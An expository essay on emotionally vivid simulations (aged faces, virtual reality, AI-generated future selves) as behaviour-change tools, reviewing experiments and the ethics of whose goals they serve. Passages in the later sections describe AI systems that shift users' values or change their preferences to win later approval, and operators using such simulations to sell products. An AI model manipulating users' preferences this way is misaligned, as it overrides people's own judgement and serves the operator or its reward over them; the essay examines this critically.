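# Emotionally vivid simulation as a tool for changing people's behaviour

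## What vivid simulations are and why they might change behaviour

A vivid simulation portrays a possible future or consequence in concrete, sensory or conversational form, so that people are supposed to feel it as well as understand it. Psychologists and designers use these simulations to change what people do now, such as how much they save, whether they exercise and which career they choose. The techniques range from age progression, in which software alters an image of a person's face to show how they may look when older, to spoken conversation with an AI character that has the user's own voice.

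*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people talk with a simulated older version of themselves. A student who hopes to teach biology at a high school in Boston, for example, answers a questionnaire about the turning points and low points of her life so far, and about the work, family and money she would like to have in 30 years. She uploads a portrait, and image software ages it by 30 years. She records her voice, and a speech model clones it. A language model then turns her answers into "future memories", first-person recollections of events that haven't happened, such as a struggling pupil finally passing biology or a field trip to a nature preserve. For seven to ten minutes she talks with her older self, which answers in her voice and draws on these memories, and she can ask whether it was worth it. The model only extends her own hopes into anecdotes,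 so its replies are not forecasts.

### Four kinds of simulation

Her conversation is one of four kinds of vivid simulation. The simplest are images of the older self. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011) put people in front of a virtual mirror showing a face of about 70 that followed their head movements. In *Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour*, Raad, Huijg and van Bodegom (2026) gave some visitors to a Dutch music festival a Snapchat filter that aged them live on screen while a three-minute recording asked them to imagine life as an older adult. Other visitors danced in a suit that mimics stiff joints, weak muscles and poor sight and hearing. In virtual reality, a person can alternate between their present and future selves. In *Stimulating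 Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, Van Gelder's research group (2026) had first-year students read questions aloud, pull a lever to "time travel", and answer from inside a body ten years older. The students then returned to their present selves and heard their recorded answers from across the table.

Conversations with an AI-generated future self differ in that a model writes the answers. In *Future You* (2024), an earlier system with the same name as the student's, these conversations were typed. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), people aged 18 to 28 who were still deciding between paths, such as medicine and engineering, met either one older self who had taken one of the paths or several who had each taken a different one.

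Simulated consequences show what follows from a choice, and the user need not appear in them. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American participants received either an AI-written letter about the climate from their own future child, a letter from a future stranger, or a factual report. In a plainer example, Raad and colleagues had a third group at the music festival estimate their life expectancy, then adjusted the figure up or down for smoking, drinking, exercise and diet.

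Self-modelling shows people a version of themselves performing a behaviour well or benefiting from it. A figure with the user's face might keep running on a treadmill, or grow slimmer as the user exercises. The figure can be the user's current age, because the aim is for users to see themselves succeed.

A simulation can combine these kinds. For example, Poonsiriwong and colleagues placed their future doctors in a clinic, portraying both an older self and the consequences of a choice. All these kinds differ from episodic future thinking, in which a person imagines a specific future event in detail without any technology. Because episodic future thinking costs almost nothing, anything more elaborate has to work better to justify its extra cost.

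### The gap between intending and doing

Most of these simulations are meant for people who already want to change but don't. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, describe a common measure of it, the share of people who intended to act but didn't. For physical activity, one meta-analysis put that share at 46%. *From Intention to Enactment* found that more than a third of Chinese undergraduates who meant to exercise regularly did not report doing so. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between the intention to exercise and exercise itself, so intention accounts for about 17% of the variation in exercise between people. Jekauc and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 23 to 28%.

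Strengthening people's intentions is only partly effective at changing their behaviour. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine* cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

Delay discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer one must wait for it, accounts for some of the gap. Its usual formula is

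V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k is a constant that sets how fast value falls with delay. Offer the student $1,000 in 30 days. If her k is 0.02 a day, the money is worth 1,000 / (1 + 0.02 × 30) = 1,000 / 1.6 = $625 to her today, and she will take an immediate $700 instead. If her k is 0.01, the same $1,000 is worth 1,000 / 1.3, or about $769, and she will wait. Her choice flips at a k of roughly 0.0143. A simulation that made her slightly more patient could thus change her decision if she started near that value, and would leave it unchanged if she started far above.

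Researchers estimate k by offering people a series of such choices. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management*, the protocol for an addiction-treatment trial, uses 27 choices and gives a typical range of 0 to 0.5 for k. At k = 0.5, the student's $1,000 would be worth $62.50. The reciprocal, 1/k, is easier to picture because it is the delay at which a reward loses half its value. *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference* uses it to express how long people in recovery from addiction are willing to wait. For the student, it is 50 days at k = 0.02 and 100 days at k = 0.01.

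The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, which can explain why people break plans they sincerely made. If k stays at 0.02 and both payments move 60 days further off, the student chooses between $700 in 60 days and $1,000 in 90. These are worth about $318 and $357 to her, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the smaller payment is only 20 days away, each is worth $500. After that the $700 looks better, and she takes it when the day comes. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* contrasts this with exponential discounting, V = Ae^(−kD), where an equal extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion, so with a single k the order never reverses. *It will be worth it, in the end* uses this reversal to explain short-term lapses that people had intended, over the long term, to avoid.

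Discounting only partly explains why people fail to follow through. In *From Intention to Enactment*, the students who followed through had stronger intentions, firmer plans and stronger exercise habits than those who did not, and an aged photograph supplies neither a plan nor a habit. Intentions also change. Jekauc and colleagues point to a study in which about half of the variation in people's intentions to be active came from changes within the same person over time. An intention that a simulation strengthens at noon may have weakened again by the evening.

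### Rival explanations

A lower k means a person is more patient, but it doesn't explain why. There are at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different expectations about which simulations should work.

Most of this research starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) compares the survival of a person to the survival of a nation. Once we know how far a people and its political system continued after a conquest, there is nothing more to discover about whether the nation "really" survived. Parfit thinks persons are similar, and that what matters in their identity over time is a set of psychological links, such as memories of earlier experiences, intentions that later actions carry out, and lasting traits. These direct links, which he calls connectedness, come in degrees and tend to weaken over the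 years, so we can describe a long life as a series of selves. In a later passage that Hershfield and colleagues quote, Parfit imagines a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. "This boy does not identify with his future self," Parfit writes, and his attitude to that self resembles his attitude to other people. Hershfield and colleagues add that, for someone in the boy's position, saving for retirement is like giving money to a stranger.

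The boy may not be making a mistake. If there is less of him around in fifty years, perhaps he can reasonably care less about that future, and a simulation that made him care more would not be correcting an error. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, replies that the standard version of this argument can justify only a form of discounting that is irrational because it leaves a person open to exploitation. Hershfield and colleagues argue more practically that the law recognises one identity throughout a person's life, however much they change inside, and that they will live in old age on what they saved when they were younger.

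Psychologists have turned Parfit's idea into a measure called future self-continuity, which covers how vividly, closely and positively a person relates to their future self. Van Gelder's group measured the three parts separately. For vividness, students rated statements such as "I have a clear image of myself in 10 years from now." For connectedness, they chose from pairs of circles, representing the present and future selves, that overlapped to different degrees. For valence, they rated how negative or positive they felt when thinking about their future. The group regards the link between valence and future-oriented behaviour as poorly established. Many questionnaires treat connectedness as the same thing as similarity. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* separates the two, and its title gives the finding. That makes some sense, since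 a person who wants to quit smoking hopes to become somebody different.

If people are held back by feeling estranged from their future selves, the aged face in the mirror has to be the user's own, and a stranger's should have little effect. Users should feel more connected to their future selves before their behaviour changes. People who initially felt distant from their older selves should have the most room to change. The simulation should affect only choices that could benefit the older self.

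Vividness might work more directly. Parfit allowed that neglect of the future could come from "some failure of imagination", and people do tend to represent distant events abstractly. Concrete detail makes an event seem nearer and likelier, and strengthens the emotion attached to it. Hershfield and colleagues repeat an observation by the economist George Loewenstein that lung specialists smoke less than other doctors, perhaps because they see blackened lungs every day. Those lungs belong to other people, so no bond with an older self is involved. In terms of the formula, the delay feels shorter or the outcome feels larger. On this account, a letter from a future child could work as well as one's own aged face, richer sensory detail should help, and the effect should fade as the image does. A vivid picture of tonight's party should be just as effective at making people favour the present.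 Albrecht and colleagues found no significant difference between typed text, a cloned voice and a moving avatar, which is some evidence against the prediction about sensory detail, although a study with groups of 23 people could easily miss a real difference.

Simulations might also work by raising self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out what a goal requires. Someone may feel close to her 60-year-old self, picture the heart attack clearly, and still not exercise because she expects to give up within a week. Watching herself succeed should help her, whereas a frightening image that she can't act on might discourage her further. If this is how simulations work, confidence should rise before behaviour changes, and the gains should be largest among people who started with little confidence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite, in that participants with a stronger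 initial sense of agency were somewhat more likely to change their decisions. However, those participants were reconsidering a career in one sitting, which is very different from carrying one out.

Plain persuasion requires none of these changes. People may go along with an option because a source that seems knowledgeable and trustworthy favours it. Hershfield and colleagues suspected early on that people might treat a computer's rendering as "more authoritative" than their own imagination, because it came from a forecasting model that looked objective. An AI-generated future self seems even more authoritative, because it is scripted to speak as someone who has lived with the outcome. If persuasion explains the effect, people should choose whichever option the script favours. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report roughly that pattern. People who met only one possible self tended to move towards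 that self's option, whether they had named it first or second. Future self-continuity rose about as much in a comparison group that met no avatar, so it is hard to attribute the difference in choices to a closer bond with the future self. Albrecht and colleagues also found that people who rated the conversation as more persuasive gained more in future self-continuity. However, they gave those ratings afterwards, and may have called the conversation persuasive because it had already affected them.

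### Reading the experiments

Researchers need experiments to tell these explanations apart, and three terms recur in descriptions of them. Randomisation means assigning people to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. An active control is a comparison group that gets a plausible alternative, such as goal-setting or guided imagination, so that attention and effort alone cannot explain a difference between the groups. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

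Van Gelder's group used all three. They randomised 321 students equally to a smartphone app, virtual reality or goal-setting alone, and the app raised vividness by about half a standard deviation more than goal-setting did (d = 0.49). Raad and colleagues instead assigned festival visitors in rotation and gave all of them some version of the treatment. The visitors' scores rose, but they might have risen without the treatment, simply because visitors answered the same health questionnaire twice within about ten minutes.

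Whichever explanation is right, a simulation that works raises a moral question about whose goals it serves. It can serve an endorsed goal, meaning one that the user holds on reflection and would still claim if told how the system is influencing her. It can also serve the operator, the company, clinic, employer or state that deploys the system, whose goals may differ from hers. A student who has resolved to save might welcome a talk with her older self, but a bank could use the same face and voice to sell her a pension plan that suits the bank. Parfit wrote that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", so their interests need special protection. A simulation can look like a way of giving them a vote. In the virtual reality sessions that van Gelder's group ran, the student supplied her older self's answers. With an AI-generated future self, a model supplies them under the operator's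 instructions, and the student still hears them in her own voice.

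## Establishing that the goal is the user's own

A bank that has a student talk to a simulation of her older self can defend this by saying that it helps her reach her goal, and a clinic that shows a smoker pictures of diseased lungs can offer the same defence. The strength of this defence depends on where the goal came from.

A smoker who has been trying to quit for years has a settled goal that he fails to act on. He can state the goal before he sees a simulation and judge afterwards whether the simulation helped. The clinic running it chooses only the method, which could still be manipulative, but the clinic doesn't have to argue about whether he should quit.

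Someone deciding between medicine and engineering does not have the goal of becoming a doctor. At most she wants to choose well, which justifies a simulation that portrays both options with equal care, but not one in which she talks only to a contented older doctor.

In the pension example, the goal comes from the bank. The bank claims to be helping the customer towards her own goal, but that is false when the conversation starts and becomes true only if the conversation persuades her. The same defence would cover any successful sales pitch. The bank could say that everyone wants security in old age, but that broader goal can't justify steering her to this pension, because paying off a mortgage and most rival pensions serve it too.

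Whether a product serves a user's own goal depends on the user as well as the product. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, describes Edna, a professor who thought joining her university's pension plan was a terrific idea but never got round to it. She was glad when the university began enrolling its staff automatically, with a right to opt out. For a colleague who had never wanted a pension, the same enrolment would have served the university's idea of what was good for him.

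### What makes a goal one's own

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about those desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, while a willing addict is content with the same craving. On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict sides with quitting even when he takes the drug, because the desire to quit is the one he wants to act on. This fits the smoker and explains why his behaviour is poor evidence of what he endorses.

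Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If a craving can be alien to a person, so can a wish about that craving, perhaps one absorbed from a disapproving family. Adding a third-order desire only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt thought the series could end when a person identifies decisively with one desire, but that leaves open what gives the decision its authority. A further, practical worry is that simulations can produce second-order desires too. Someone who has just met a simulated older self, wheezing, may want to want to exercise, and may lose that wish within hours. Frankfurt's account also doesn't help much with the career choice, where the difficulty is usually that the person doesn't know what either life would be like.

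Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler hold that a nudge, a way of presenting options that steers people but leaves them free to choose, should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". One of Sunstein's examples is Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. Graphic pictures of lung cancer on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad he did. Ted wanted to quit beforehand and approves afterwards, so a frightening simulation of consequences can meet this standard.

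It is less clear how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, his reply to Sunstein, the economist Sugden (2017) objects that the question is very easy to say yes to, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools for restraining themselves, such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly 0.1% of users a week, and under 6% a year even if nobody pressed the button twice. Many of the others may have had nothing to restrain, so the figure can't show how many people with a problem refuse help. Still, people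 can admit to weak willpower in general without asking for a particular intervention.

A gambler who presses the button is making an advance commitment, often called a Ulysses contract. Homer's Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore his pleas for release. In psychiatry, a person with a recurring illness may sign such a contract while well, authorising treatment that she expects to refuse when ill. A smoker could likewise ask an app to show him his aged face whenever he is about to buy cigarettes. Such a request is better evidence of endorsement than a general wish to quit, because he has foreseen that he will object at that moment and has said how to treat the objection.

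Holding a user to an earlier request can still go wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. When Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, he knew what the Sirens would do to him and that the danger would end once the ship had passed, but Alice's instruction has no end date. Her new request may be the lapse she foresaw, or she may have recovered and changed her mind. The assistant could more easily tell which if she had named the temptation, set an end date and left herself a way to cancel the instruction after a delay.

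Designers also can't assume that people who want help want to commit themselves in advance. *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) let 240 people choose up to three features for an app that a language model then built for them. Of these people, 53.3% chose reminders and only 23.3% chose pre-commitment.

### Siding with the future self

If the student in the discounting example takes the $700 after all, a designer who calls this a lapse is assuming that her earlier plan was right and reflected her real preference. Plans made far in advance can also be misguided, since people agree to punishing exercise regimes partly because the effort is months away. Simulations of old age favour the older self more openly. They give the 70-year-old a face and perhaps a voice, without making the 25-year-old's reasons for spending the money now, such as travel or helping a parent, equally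 vivid. Akhlaghi, in *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, considers it arbitrary to privilege either the present or the future person's interests in choices that change who people are.

A designer who shows users an aged version of their own face needs a view of how much the future should count. Defenders of these simulations can try to avoid that value judgement by citing Parfit's point that future selves have no vote, and saying that the aged face only corrects the imbalance. But the designer can't know when the correction has gone far enough without making the judgement.

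Sunstein's distinction between means and ends works better. A satnav can find a better route than the driver can, but the driver sets the destination, and Sunstein calls this paternalism about means. Sugden objects that the word "paternalistic" loses any useful meaning if it covers satnavs, road atlases and chefs, but the distinction holds even if the label is wrong. The smoker has already decided how much his later health matters compared with his cigarettes, so the clinic can act on his value judgement rather than its own. This justification doesn't apply to someone who has thought about old age and still prefers to spend her money young. A designer who showed her a regretful older self would be using it to argue against her preference, and she should know that.

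### When the simulation creates the endorsement

Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, liked talking on his phone while driving to work. Vivid warnings made him stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He had no wish to stop beforehand, so the warnings themselves caused his later approval of them.

Few people would mind in Jonathan's case, since his calls endangered others. The case of Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure about an operation, is harder. He will have the operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and decline if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He will be equally content either way, so both outcomes pass by his own judgement. Sunstein accepts this, and suggests asking directly which outcome improves people's welfare, or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Sugden doubts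 that Thomas's contentment is stable. Just before the operation he might read a medical website with the opposite emphasis and wish he had chosen differently. If his judgement depends on the framing, it can't be used to decide which framing the doctor should have chosen.

A career adds a further difficulty, because the choice changes the person who will judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that they teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and change their core preferences and life goals. Falling in love for the first time does both. Someone who becomes a doctor will probably acquire a doctor's values and judge her choice by them, whereas as an engineer she would have judged it by an engineer's values. In *As Judged by Themselves*,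 Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the standard gives no unique answer for such choices, since people might be happy either way. Evidence about welfare might settle the choice, although they acknowledge serious questions about whether the two lives can be compared on one scale.

This undermines much of what an AI-generated older doctor can offer. If Paul is right, no description will convey what the work would be like for her. Akhlaghi points out that even a father who has held his own baby doesn't know what holding one would be like for his brother, and the generated doctor has never treated a patient. She can learn little from its contentment either, because she might well have been content if she had chosen differently. In the career-choice experiment, people who met one possible self tended to move towards it. A system can therefore steer someone into a life and later cite her satisfaction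 as proof that it steered her well.

Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they would become. The right is stronger the more a choice is likely to change someone's core values, though serious harm to others can outweigh it. He thinks even rational persuasion can infringe it, since good arguments may still deprive a person of the chance to work out such a decision for herself. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, grant that his point is true and important, but think the new right only obscures it. Designers can manage without the right, because a person's later approval can't justify having steered her towards one choice if she would probably have approved of either.

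### Earlier self, later self or both

Carroll and colleagues make the disagreement between selves precise. Write R_θ(a) for how good an action a seems to a person in state of mind θ, and suppose that an AI system's actions can change θ. Simplified to leave out the person's circumstances, the totals over three actions are:

Earlier self: R_θ0(a0) + R_θ0(a1) + R_θ0(a2)

Later self: R_θ3(a0) + R_θ3(a1) + R_θ3(a2)

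Self at each moment: R_θ0(a0) + R_θ1(a1) + R_θ2(a2)

In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates each exposure to them at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each at +100. Three exposures therefore total −300 by his original ratings and +300 by his later ones. If Bob rates each exposure by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and converting him is still the best policy. A system that maximises later approval can therefore produce that approval by changing the user's preferences.

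The same numbers could describe Jonathan, with −100 for his irritation at the warnings and +100 for his later gratitude, and in his case the influence looks like help. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can change whether the influence seems desirable. The ratings don't record why a person changed, so a designer needs other evidence of the reason.

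Relying on the earlier self protects Bob, but it can also trap people. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, then by this rule the system should keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The rule can also make people miserable. Derek, whom they adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

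They also test a standard that requires agreement. The system may act only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, which makes the rule too strict for general use. A looser version suits vivid simulations better. The user must want help with the goal before the simulation, and must still want it some time afterwards. The three standards then give different answers for the three starting points:

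| Standard | Smoker who wants to quit | Student choosing a career | Customer with no wish for a pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Help him quit, even if he later changes his mind | Help her choose, without favouring a career | Don't steer her |
| Later self | Help him if he will be glad | Steer her to any career she will come to like | Sell it if she will be satisfied |
| Both | Help him, and stop if he changes his mind | Help her choose, and check that she still wants the help | Don't steer her |

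A drawback of requiring both is that it would rule out the warnings that changed Jonathan's mind, unless something other than his own goal, such as the safety of other drivers, justified them. The restriction seems right for a company selling pensions, though.

### A procedure for eliciting the goal

Requiring both judgements means asking the user at least twice, and the first time should be before they have seen or talked to anything. Even a conversation designed to be neutral can shift what people say they value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas that set personal against social interests, and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The models were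 instructed to help people think without recommending anything. Those who had talked to a model moved further towards personal interests than those who had read the text (d = 0.37 to 0.51), mainly by giving more weight to values such as achievement. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, minutes later.

The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra reflection may explain some of the shift. The participants were advising strangers, so the effect on their own goals could be larger or smaller. Their ratings of the AI didn't predict how much they shifted, which suggests that asking users what they thought of the system would not reveal its influence. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the interaction, separately from it, or again after a delay. A short written form is therefore a better place to ask about goals than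 the start of a chat with a simulated older self.

The form should also record the user's reasons and how confident she is, because reasons collected afterwards may not be entirely hers. In the same experiment, the advice people gave shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

A tool should record the user's confidence twice, when she names the goal and again when she has worked out what it involves. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) randomised 543 people in Britain to set a personal goal with one of five chatbots. The plainest worked like a form. Another asked for whatever was missing, such as a deadline or a way to measure success, which raised the average specificity of goals from 2.15 to 3.41 out of 4 and the quality of plans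 from 0.85 to 3.29 out of 4. But people who used the most elaborate chatbot, which combined guidance, suggestions and feedback, were less inclined to act on their plans than people who used the form-like one (5.22 against 5.87).

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that people's intention may have fallen because spelling out a goal showed them what they would have to do or give up to reach it, or because the chatbot made the goal feel less like their own. If the first explanation is right, the lower intention was the better-informed one. A designer who then used an emotional simulation to raise it again would be overriding the user's judgement in the name of the user's own goal. The chatbots also didn't help users choose a goal. Schimpf and colleagues recommend that future systems start with that choice, partly by having users compare the future they want with the obstacles they face now.

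The full experiment by Ahmed and colleagues suggests that asking users whether a programme feels like their own gives only weak evidence that the goal is theirs. The 300 participants chose to walk more, eat better or cut screen time, and put the goal in their own words. Some received an app that a model had built from their goal, the features they chose and their answers to three questions about their interests and lives. They felt more ownership of the app than people whose app was built from the goal and chosen features alone (3.49 against 2.88 out of 5, d = 0.42), although this comparison was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. Being able to revise the app made no detectable difference. People seem to have felt that the app was theirs because they recognised themselves in it, and a bank could produce the same feeling by working details of a customer's life into its pitch.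 The generated apps also did no better than a fixed one on the main outcomes, including the intention to change, and the researchers did not measure behaviour.

A good form should also ask the user what would count against the goal. None of these three experiments tested the effect of asking this, so the case for it rests on argument. If the user later gives up the goal for a reason she wrote down at the start, she has probably changed her mind in a way she would recognise. If she adopts a new goal for reasons that first appeared in the simulation's script, the designer should suspect that the script caused the change. The designer can also use her answer to set when the system should stop.

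A system built to move people should wait more than two weeks before asking them again about their goals. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in values that faded within minutes, but they cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot prompted to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. The new answer means little unless it is compared with the old one, because Bob, once converted, will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories every time. People's goals also change on their own, so the operator needs a comparison group that saw no simulation.

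The student who hopes to teach biology might write on the form that she is fairly sure about teaching because she loved tutoring, and that she would reconsider if she still dreaded the classroom after a term of practice. Talking to a simulation of her older self as a teacher can then help her keep up with her training. If she writes that she is torn between teaching and medicine, she should meet both the older teacher and the older doctor, or neither. If her form doesn't mention a pension and she wants one after talking to the bank's simulation of her, the bank has sold her on the idea and can't justify the simulation as serving her own goal.

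## Showing people their older selves in images and virtual reality

Suppose the student wrote on her form that she wants to start saving for old age. The simplest simulation a designer can offer her is a picture of her face at 70. Making it takes only a photograph and some software, and because the picture contains no words, the designer can't use it to recommend one pension over another.

### From photograph to older self

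For their virtual mirror, Hershfield and colleagues photographed each student from the front and the side. A program located key points on the face, built a three-dimensional model, and altered the model's shape and texture until it resembled a 70-year-old. The program couldn't age hair, so an artist coloured it grey by hand.

Newer systems do most of this automatically. *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* describes a Dutch trial of FutureU, a programme that comes as a smartphone app and in virtual reality. App users took a selfie, an online service aged it by ten years, and a second program turned the result into a three-dimensional head. For virtual reality, the researchers added a body, using sliders to match a standard male or female figure to the student's build and skin colour.

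Hershfield and colleagues aged every photo with the same settings, so the resulting faces are less personalized as forecasts than they appear. A smoker's face, for example, would have aged no faster than a non-smoker's. A designer who wants to show the effects of a habit, such as drug use, has to add the damage deliberately.

The designer also chooses how far ahead to look. Hershfield and colleagues were studying retirement, so they aged students' images by about 50 years. The Dutch researchers used ten years, which suits goals such as finishing a degree and starting a career, although a 20-year-old may look much the same at 30. *A virtual-reality based intervention on thoughts of the future self* (Webb and van Gelder, 2025) describes a planned trial in which people with depression or suicidal thoughts meet versions of themselves one week and ten years older.

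The older face can stay neutral or react to what the user does. The user can either look at the older self or seem to occupy its body, an impression researchers call embodiment. Creating this impression takes a headset, a mirror and synchronised movement. In the Hershfield laboratory, the headset showed a white room with the same dimensions as the real one. When the experimenter asked the student to turn round, she saw the face assigned to her in a virtual mirror. Sensors tracked her position and the angle of her head, so the figure in the mirror nodded and tilted its head when she did. She watched it for 60 to 75 seconds.

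A system can also have the user switch between her present and future bodies. Van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, built a version for convicted offenders. Each man first moved in front of a mirror as his present self, while software estimated his virtual body's posture from his headset and two hand controllers. He then sorted 24 cards, with statements such as "I have debts" and "I take care of my health", by whether they applied to him. Pulling a lever moved him to the other side of a table and into a body ten years older, where a second mirror showed him his aged face. There he sorted the cards that applied to him into "good for me" and "bad for me". Back in his present body, he saw the totals and answered questions about his way of life. He then returned to the older body one last time to record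 some advice, which he heard as his present self.

He supplied all the advice and judgements, but the researchers determined which parts of his life he examined by choosing the cards and questions.

### Saving hypothetical money

Hershfield and colleagues ran four experiments on whether seeing an aged face makes people save more. In the first, 50 students looked into the virtual mirror, where half saw their current face and half saw their face at 70. Each then talked briefly in the virtual room with an assistant who asked questions such as "What is your passion in life?" After taking off the headset, the students imagined unexpectedly receiving $1,000 and divided it among a retirement fund, a checking account, something nice for someone special, and a fun and extravagant occasion.

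Students who had seen their older face put an average of $172 into the retirement fund, against $80 for the others (d = 0.52). The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if seeing the face had no effect) was 0.035, but the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The amounts also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of $214 and $130, so a few large ones could account for much of the difference.

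The researchers found no more negative emotion among the students who saw an aged face, which they checked because gloom might have put those students off planning a party. A harder problem was that someone who has just seen herself at 70 and is then asked about a retirement fund can easily guess what the experiment is about. If that guess changes her answers, the change is called a demand effect.

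The second experiment was designed to remove it. Twenty-one participants spent three minutes describing how they resembled the older person in the mirror, who had either their own aged face or that of another participant of the same sex and race. The experimenter then pretended to be surprised that the session had finished early, and said they could earn the rest of their pay by taking a survey for other researchers. They chose from three surveys, all of which led to the same questions about money. One set of questions offered a choice between smaller sums now and larger sums in 10 to 75 days, and each participant received a third of the value of one of their choices, picked at random. The other two sets were about rewards 35 to 40 years away and spending in retirement.

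Participants who had seen their own aged face were more patient across the three sets combined (p = 0.056). The researchers concluded that they had ruled out demand effects and the mere thought of ageing as explanations. The study's purpose was well disguised, but that conclusion is too strong for a result from 21 people that narrowly misses the 0.05 significance threshold.

Seeing one's own aged face had a larger effect than seeing a stranger's, which somewhat favours the estrangement explanation. But that explanation doesn't predict an effect on the short delays, because a payment next month doesn't benefit the student at 70. The groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on the short delays, compared with about 0.5 on each of the retirement questions. If the difference on short delays is real, seeing the face did something broader than make students care about their old age.

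The third experiment used a web page instead of virtual reality. The researchers photographed 42 students looking happy, sad and neutral, and blended the photos into 11 expressions from saddest to happiest. A few weeks later, each student used a slider to choose how much of a future salary, from 0% to 10%, to put towards retirement. Figures on either side showed how the choice would affect income now and in retirement. As a nudge, the page also showed half the students their face at about 65, which became happier as they saved more and sadder as they saved less. The other half saw their current face, which became sadder as they saved more and happier as they saved less.

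The group with the older face chose to save 6.76% of salary and the other group 5.20% (p = 0.023, d = 0.77), after the researchers excluded two people with outlying choices from the older-face group. This difference reflects the effects of both faces, since the older one encouraged saving and the other discouraged it. Students may also have moved the slider towards whichever end produced a smile, regardless of the face's age. Even if the sad face works, using it to influence someone may be questionable.

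In the fourth experiment, the faces had neutral expressions. Thirty-eight American adults aged 18 to 35, recruited online, used the same slider beside a picture of themselves either now or at about 65. Those who saw the older picture allotted 6.17% of salary, and the others 4.41% (p = 0.029, d = 0.74). This result is the most useful of the four for a designer, because the groups differed only in the age of the face and an ordinary photo was enough to produce the effect. The difference was about as large as with the changing expressions, so there is little sign that the sad face added anything.

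People who saw the older picture also reported more future self-continuity, measured by how similar they felt to themselves in ten years' time (4.39 against 3.25 out of 7, p = 0.057). A statistical analysis suggested that this accounted for part of the effect on saving. But the average participant was 26, so the question was about themselves at 36, while the picture showed them at about 65. Seeing the picture may have made people feel closer to their future selves in general, or they may have answered with the picture in mind.

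The four experiments involved about 150 people, and almost all the money was hypothetical. Everyone made their choices while seeing the face or shortly afterwards. Hershfield and colleagues argued that the effect may not need to last, since people usually set their pension contribution once and rarely revisit it. If so, a short-lived effect could change how much people save for years, provided they see the face when they make that decision.

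### Beyond university students

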